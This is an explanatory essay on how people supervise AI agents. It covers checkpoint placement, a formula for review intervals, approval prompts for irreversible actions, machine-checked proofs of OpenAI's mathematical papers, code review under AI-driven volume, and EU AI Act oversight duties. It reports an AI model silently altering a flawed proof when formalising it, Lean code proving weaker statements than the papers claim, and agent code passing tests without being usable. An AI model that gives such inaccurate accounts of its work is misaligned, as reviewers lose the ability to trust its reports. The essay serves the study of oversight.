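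People don't always interrupt an agent because they caught an error. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups. The typical turn lasted 45 seconds, so the data provide little evidence of how people supervise an agent that works all night.

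Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the results with the 1,053 testers support it. Neither study tested a rule that requires a few larger checkpoints, so these results don't count against one.

### Mistakes that look like good work

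Independent experiments are closer to the accountant's task, because participants had to judge whether work was correct. These experiments are smaller, and in most of them people missed many errors.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant based on GPT-3.5 for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Depending on their group, participants could edit the assistant's plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or do neither. Three of the six plans had faults, and 79% to 97% of the people who could not edit the plans trusted each faulty one. The plans were tidy and covered most of what the user had asked for, which probably made them convincing.

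One faulty plan put two currency exchanges into a single step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always left out one of the exchanges. Some participants could edit the plan to split the step, but only 10% to 13% of them got the right result.

Editing could also spoil a good plan. The assistant set an alarm correctly 95% of the time when nobody intervened and 75% of the time when people could edit its plan but not its actions. Correcting actions helped more consistently. On a travel task, the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and letting people correct its actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Averaged over all six tasks, the success rate was 54% when nobody intervened and 56% when people could intervene in both its plan and its actions, a difference that could easily be chance.

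GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and the plans followed a rigid format that participants had only just learned. Claude Code's users, who reject many more plans, are usually working on their own projects. An accountant who knows the billing would have a similar advantage, at least for the parts of a plan about billing.

Showing people more of the agent's steps doesn't necessarily help them catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. In one task, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. One participant who was ordering a pizza read in the agent's log that three items were in the basket and believed it, although there were only two.

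The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. This complicates process supervision, because an orderly list of steps can reassure a reader who hasn't checked any of them.

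Whether people catch a mistake depends heavily on how visible it is. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes it had a defect that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the defects that passed the checks while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general tests that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

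A checkpoint should therefore give the reader something that will look wrong if the work is wrong. The agent could apply the conversion rules to twenty old invoices, including credit notes and part-payments, and show the results beside the originals. The accountant would then look for changed totals, which is much easier than noticing that a rule is missing from two pages of sensible text. The accountant should choose the invoices, because an agent that has overlooked credit notes won't include any.

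### Five places to put a checkpoint

| Checkpoint | What it is good for | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| On the plan | Correcting the aim or the order before any work is wasted | Missing steps, and mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| Before an irreversible act | Preventing damage that more work can't repair | Danger that the request for approval doesn't show |
| At intervals | Finding hidden mistakes before much else depends on them | Whatever the reader overlooks |
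| At the agent's request | Choices and facts that only the user can supply | Mistakes the agent is confident about |
| At the end | Finding pieces that don't fit together | Nothing in particular, but an early mistake may mean redoing most of the job |

The case for checking early is fairly strong. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked 48 people to supervise simulated agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps, such as filling a shopping basket or editing a picture. Participants checked either only at the end or also at intermediate points, chosen using a mathematical model to save time. The extra checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them.

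The extra checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong near the beginning, but by only 2% when it went wrong in the middle. They increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late, because people had stopped to approve work that was fine. Each check was also 38% shorter on average, since there was less to review.

These results are about time, not how many errors people miss. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, so participants had reason to expect one. An accountant who has just approved five correct pieces has less reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

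For the invoicing job, the results suggest putting the most careful reviews after the table design and the conversion rules, since most later pieces depend on them. Reviewing the plan before that work starts takes very little effort and can catch a wrong aim, such as moving only this year's invoices, but not errors in the conversion rules, which haven't been written yet.

Agents also create checkpoints by stopping to ask questions. In the February 2026 data, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that the gap widened as tasks got harder. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of its stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify vague or incomplete requests, and 11% were to ask for approval.

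Such questions are a good use of a person's time when the person knows something the agent doesn't, such as which of two rounding rules the company uses. But the agent must recognise its own uncertainty to ask them, and an agent that has never heard of the yearly tax export has no reason to ask about it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

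Scheduled reviews can make up for some of this. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent can request a review at any time, and the harness also orders one after a set number of steps. Another model reviews the work and decides whether to continue or return to an earlier state. It also schedules the next review, sooner if the work looks doubtful and later if it is going well. A company could use a human reviewer instead.

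### How long should an agent work between reviews?

Operators of large computers have faced a similar question for decades. They must decide how often to save the state of a long calculation, because a failure destroys the work done since the last save. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) extended the theory to errors that stay hidden until somebody runs a check. An agent's mistakes are often hidden in this way, and a simple version of the theory applies to them.

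Suppose an agent does W hours of work between reviews, measured in expert hours, and each review takes a person V hours. The agent makes a serious mistake once every M hours on average. Each mistake stays hidden until the next review, and the agent then redoes all the work since the previous review. Redoing an hour of work costs r times as much as an hour of the reviewer's time.

One review for every W hours of work costs V/W per hour. The chance of a mistake between two reviews is about W/M, and putting it right costs rW. The average cost of redoing work is therefore rW²/M for each interval, or rW/M per hour. Adding the two gives:

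Cost per hour of work = V/W + rW/M

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where a small change in W makes no difference, which means that −V/W² + r/M = 0. Solving for W gives:

W = √(VM/r)

At this point the company spends equal amounts on reviewing and on redoing work. The standard formula for computer crashes, which Aupy and colleagues attribute to Young, has an extra 2 under the square root because a crash is noticed at once and wastes half an interval on average, while a hidden mistake wastes the whole interval.

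Under the constant-failure model, an agent with a 16-hour time horizon makes a fatal mistake once every 23 hours on average (16 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). If a review takes half an hour and redone work costs as much as review time, the best interval is √(0.5 × 23), or 3.4 hours. If redone work costs a tenth as much, it is 10.7 hours. The table gives the cost of each choice in minutes of the reviewer's time per hour of work:

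| Time between reviews | Redoing costs as much as reviewing | Redoing costs a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 20.2 minutes | 15.5 minutes |
| 3.4 hours | 17.7 minutes | 9.7 minutes |
| 10.7 hours | 30.7 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| 16 hours | 43.6 minutes | 6.0 minutes |

The two-hour pieces of the invoicing job are close to the best choice if redoing work is expensive. If redoing work is cheap, they cost almost three times as much as necessary, and a company would lose very little by checking only at the end.

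As the agent's time gets cheaper and the accountant's half-hour doesn't, r falls and the best interval grows, which pushes companies towards rarer reviews. Better agents also lengthen the best interval, because M increases. If time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, as METR has estimated for recent years, M would be about seven times as long after a year and the best interval about 2.6 times as long. A company that followed the formula would review less and less often, even if its reviewers were as good as ever at finding mistakes.

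The formula is only an approximation when the interval is a large part of M, because the agent may fail again while redoing the work. Accounting for repeated failures and the extra review after each one shortens the intervals to about 3.2 and 8.5 hours. If redone work costs only a hundredth as much as review time, the corrected interval is about 17 hours, which is longer than the whole invoicing job, so only the final review would remain.

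Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived a related rule for language-model agents and tested it with GPT-6 Astra. They used separate data to predict which interval between checks would use the fewest resources overall, and the predictions were right for every amount of resources per check they tried. A program did the checking, so the tests support the arithmetic but don't show how well the rule works with a human reader.

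When a person does the review, reading time usually grows with the amount of work. If each hour of work adds two minutes of reading, the company spends those two minutes however it spaces the reviews. Only the fixed part of a review, such as finding the files and remembering the job, should therefore count towards V. If that part takes ten minutes and an hour of redone work costs as much as an hour of review, the best interval is about two hours.

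Reviewers also miss mistakes. If each review has an independent chance c of catching a mistake, the mistake survives for 1/c intervals on average, and the best interval becomes √(cVM/r). A reviewer who catches half of the mistakes should therefore check every 2.4 hours instead of every 3.4. But this assumes that a reviewer who missed a mistake once is just as likely to notice it next time. It also ignores fatigue, which may lower the catch rate as reviews become more frequent, so improving what the reviewer sees will probably help more than adding reviews.

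Mistakes don't happen at a steady rate either, and some do far more damage to later work than others. A company could use the formula to estimate how many reviews it can afford, then place them after the decisions that matter most.

### Acts that can't be undone

The formula assumes that the worst outcome is wasted work. If the agent sends 4,000 wrong invoices to customers, redoing the calculation won't unsend them, and the harm doesn't depend on how long ago somebody last reviewed the work. When an action can't be undone, a check is useful only before the agent takes it.

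Such a check is worth making when p × c × L is greater than V, where p is the chance that the act is wrong, c is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the damage in hours, and V is the hours the check takes. Suppose switching to the new database has a 2% chance of sending out wrong invoices, which would take 200 hours to clear up. A half-hour check that catches half of such mistakes saves two hours on average. If it caught only 13.6% of them, the testers' rate, it would still save slightly more than the half-hour it takes. The agent's price isn't part of this calculation, so a cheaper agent is no reason to skip the check.

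These acts may be rare enough for a person to give each one proper attention. Anthropic had Claude assess a sample of almost a million tool calls by agents using its models, and Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the invoicing agent's 600 calls would include about five. But Claude had limited context for its judgements, and a database move may well involve more irreversible acts than average.

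Some users who otherwise let agents run freely already work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto still checks every tool call by hand when an agent is changing live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

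An approval request has to show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

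*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* argues that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the command, elsewhere in the job. The command that points the invoicing system at its new database could be a single harmless-looking line. Whether it is safe depends on whether the last payments have been copied, whether the test invoices matched and whether the old database can still take over. The person approving it needs those three facts more than the command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools make an action's consequences clear and show whether the user can reverse it.

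A company can also change the job so that fewer actions are irreversible. It could keep the old database up to date for a month after the switch, or have the new system prepare invoices without sending them until someone has compared a batch. A mistake would then mean redoing some work, and the interval formula would apply again. Checkly's staged move had this advantage, because the faulty retries appeared on its internal accounts before any customer depended on them.

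## How do people use and answer for the result?

After the company moves its invoicing system, customers will ask about their bills, auditors will ask how it converted its records, and in two years an engineer may have to change the tax rules. In the eight-piece version, the accountant read and approved the conversion rules and can therefore answer many of these questions. If the rule for credit notes turns out to be wrong, the company can correct the rules document and the pieces that depend on it. It can also reuse the rules when it moves another branch's invoices.

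If one agent did the whole job, or a model split it up and nobody read the pieces, somebody has to find the conversion rules in the code before the company can answer an auditor's questions. The person who has to judge the finished system often didn't follow the work.

### 722 papers in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, which told it to present a full solution even if the problem was open. Each solution took about three hours' worth of computing on average. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the families,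 so mathematicians had no account of how the model reached the other results.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers a day later. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI says it found the error in an internal audit. It also revised 14 other papers, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim.

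A referee who spent one working week on each paper would need about 15 years to get through the whole set. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the papers in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and a machine had checked only one of those. Another mathematician found even going through the abstracts overwhelming. Many of the papers are also hard to read. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calls some of them AI slop, and Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

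Publishing the results as separate papers helped, because OpenAI could withdraw three and leave the other 719 in place. But readers of each paper have to judge a complete argument without being able to question its author at a seminar.

### What a proof checker settles

About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code.

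On Buzzard's blog, the Xena Project, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions for judging how far people can rely on such a check. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* summarises them. Is the statement in the code the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Computers can do most of the work on the last three, but the first needs a person who understands the mathematics.

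Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but also allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement, although nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous, because the result could be true and easy to prove but not the statement people wanted.

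Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main result in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

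When a machine checks a proof, how much people still have to read depends on the statement and its definitions, not the proof's length. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The statement takes one line and uses a definition that was already in Lean's standard library. By contrast, a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

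Lean itself can also be wrong. Its release notes describe kernel flaws that could have let a false proof through. Only an independently written checker would have caught some of them. Xataka reports that in the Riemann case, dozens of people compiled the code and every version of the kernel accepted the proof.

### What it leaves to people

A valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors without mentioning the change and returned a proof that compiled.

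Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. Anyone who wants to build on the paper's method still has to check it.

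Checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem answers the original question, either. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is mathematically sound. A group of physicists later released the Lean code. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. Only people who understand both the theorem and the problem can decide who is right.

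People also want to use a proof. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, argue that machine-checked code is worth little if nobody uses it. Earlier in 2026, a company's AI finished a Lean proof about packing spheres that a group of mathematicians was already working on. The group tried to tidy the AI's code, found this more trouble than it was worth, and threw it away. They still used plenty of AI help to write their own version. Avigad and colleagues praise two other AI results, OpenAI's on distances between points and Anthropic's on the Riemann zeta function, because they added to people's understanding and other mathematicians built on them.

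A company could end up with an invoicing system that works but that its own staff can't explain or change. It might reasonably accept this if it plans to replace the system within a year.

### More code for each reviewer

Most software has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, so companies rely on tests and on people who review one another's changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, it was labeling about 90% of changes as AI-written.

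| | Earlier level | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes that at least one other person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of changes that no other person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of such changes must have grown about ninefold.

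The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They add that code review both catches faults and spreads knowledge among colleagues. An AI reviewer may catch the faults, but nobody else at the company learns how the code works.

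The shift is smaller in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests a few very prolific contributors account for much of it.

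More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. Review may be holding releases back, but so may testing, planning and a shortage of features that customers want.

### Code that passes its tests

Passing tests is also a poor sign that code is ready to use. In 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to add to the project. METR estimated that fixing the code that passed would take 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task. Typical faults included missing documentation, too few new tests and poor organisation, which the existing tests didn't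 measure.

In March 2026, METR asked maintainers to review code written by AI agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. It concluded that the maintainers would reject about half of the code. The agents were released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to comments.

At the company in He and colleagues' study, developers still merged 85% of all changes in the later period, down from 91%. The two results don't conflict, because these developers could steer the AI, repair its work and decide what to submit. The results suggest that much of the work of making AI-written code usable happens before formal review, and that when an agent runs overnight, developers have to do this work in the morning.

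### Making a large result reviewable

Companies can ask for smaller deliveries, though the evidence that this helps is mostly indirect. In the study of 802 developers, AI-written changes were about 56% larger than other changes by the same people and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. But the delay remained after He and colleagues allowed for size, so smaller changes alone wouldn't have removed it. Small pieces also help only if a reader can judge them separately. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes an arrangement that allows this in Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). One mathematician sets the architecture of a proof, and people around the world fill in the holes. Since each hole has an exact statement and Lean checks whatever goes into it, nobody has to trust the person or model that filled it.

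A company can also write its tests before the work begins, as Checkly did for its overnight rewrite. A Lean tool called Comparator applies the same idea to proofs. According to Lean's reference manual, users should write the theorem's statement in a trusted file, and Comparator then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. This protects against an agent that makes the problem easier without saying so, but only if the person wrote the right statement.

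Software can occasionally have this kind of guarantee too. Slides from Lean (2026) describe an AI that rewrote zlib, a program for compressing files, and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. The proof covers every possible input, which no set of tests could do. But the same theorem would hold for a program that never made a file smaller, so someone still has to test the compression. For the invoicing job, the accountant could write down before the work starts that every customer must owe the same amount in both systems. This check would catch a lost payment, but not an invoice sent to the wrong address.

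Records of decisions should help people who need to understand the work later, such as the engineer who has to change the tax rules in two years. But there is little direct evidence that they improve a reviewer's judgement, and the display of assumptions that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested mainly made people faster. A record can still be worth keeping because it shows things that the finished product can't, such as whether the agent chose a rounding rule deliberately.

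The most practical improvement may be to link each claim to its evidence. OpenAI published an earlier set of ten mathematical advances in August 2026, with an index that gives the exact name and location of the formal statement for each of 12 main results. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, someone checking the translation has 12 statements to read instead of 249 pages. Nobody seems to have measured how much time this saves or how many mistakes it helps people find, but such an index would make a mismatch like the one in the Lech paper much easier to spot, since a reader could compare the two statements side by side. The invoicing agent could supply a similar index, listing each conversion rule with the code that implements it, the old invoices that test it and the name of whoever approved it.

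### Who answers for it

In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs but states that its system generated the arguments. It considers this more honest than naming a human author. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quotes the mathematician Fournier-Facio, who wants OpenAI to meet the same academic standards as everyone else now that it takes part in high-level research. Besides correctness, mathematicians expect an author to credit earlier work and explain the argument. OpenAI can withdraw a faulty paper without fully understanding it, but it needs people who understand the paper to meet the other two standards.

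A company that splits its invoicing job can say who approved each piece, which makes it easier to find where a mistake began. But splitting the job can leave nobody responsible for the whole. In the tax-rounding mismatch, both reviewers did their jobs and the invoices were still wrong. If a single agent does the invoicing, the manager who gave the instruction and accepted the system is clearly responsible, even if they had no realistic way of finding the fault.

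The European Union's AI Act has rules about this for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Moving an invoicing system wouldn't normally count, and neither would proving a theorem. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

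- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU's 2026 amendments moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

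Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It doesn't prescribe either design or generally require a person to approve every step. Suppose a company uses AI agents to rank 500 job applicants. If the task is split, one agent could extract each applicant's qualifications, another compare them with the job's requirements, and a third produce the ranking. A recruiter who doubts one applicant's position can look up the extracted qualifications, find that the agent missed a degree, and correct that entry. This makes it much easier to interpret the output and override part of it. If a single agent returns only the ranking, the recruiter can still reject the list or move someone up it, but has to search the record of the agent's steps to find out why the applicant ranked low.

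A single agent may be easier to stop, because there is only one run to halt. In a split system, the stop command has to reach every subagent, including any that another agent started.

People may rely too much on the AI in both designs. A recruiter who approves hundreds of small results may stop reading them, as many of Claude Code's testers apparently did with permission prompts. Recruiters may also accept a polished final ranking without question because it looks complete. Telling people about automation bias won't necessarily prevent it, so a company could also occasionally slip in a few applications with known errors and measure how many the recruiter catches.

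Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That support arguably includes time to read. At five minutes each, checking all 500 applicants would take a recruiter about 42 hours, so the company would have to choose which to check. It should include some that the agents ranked near the bottom.
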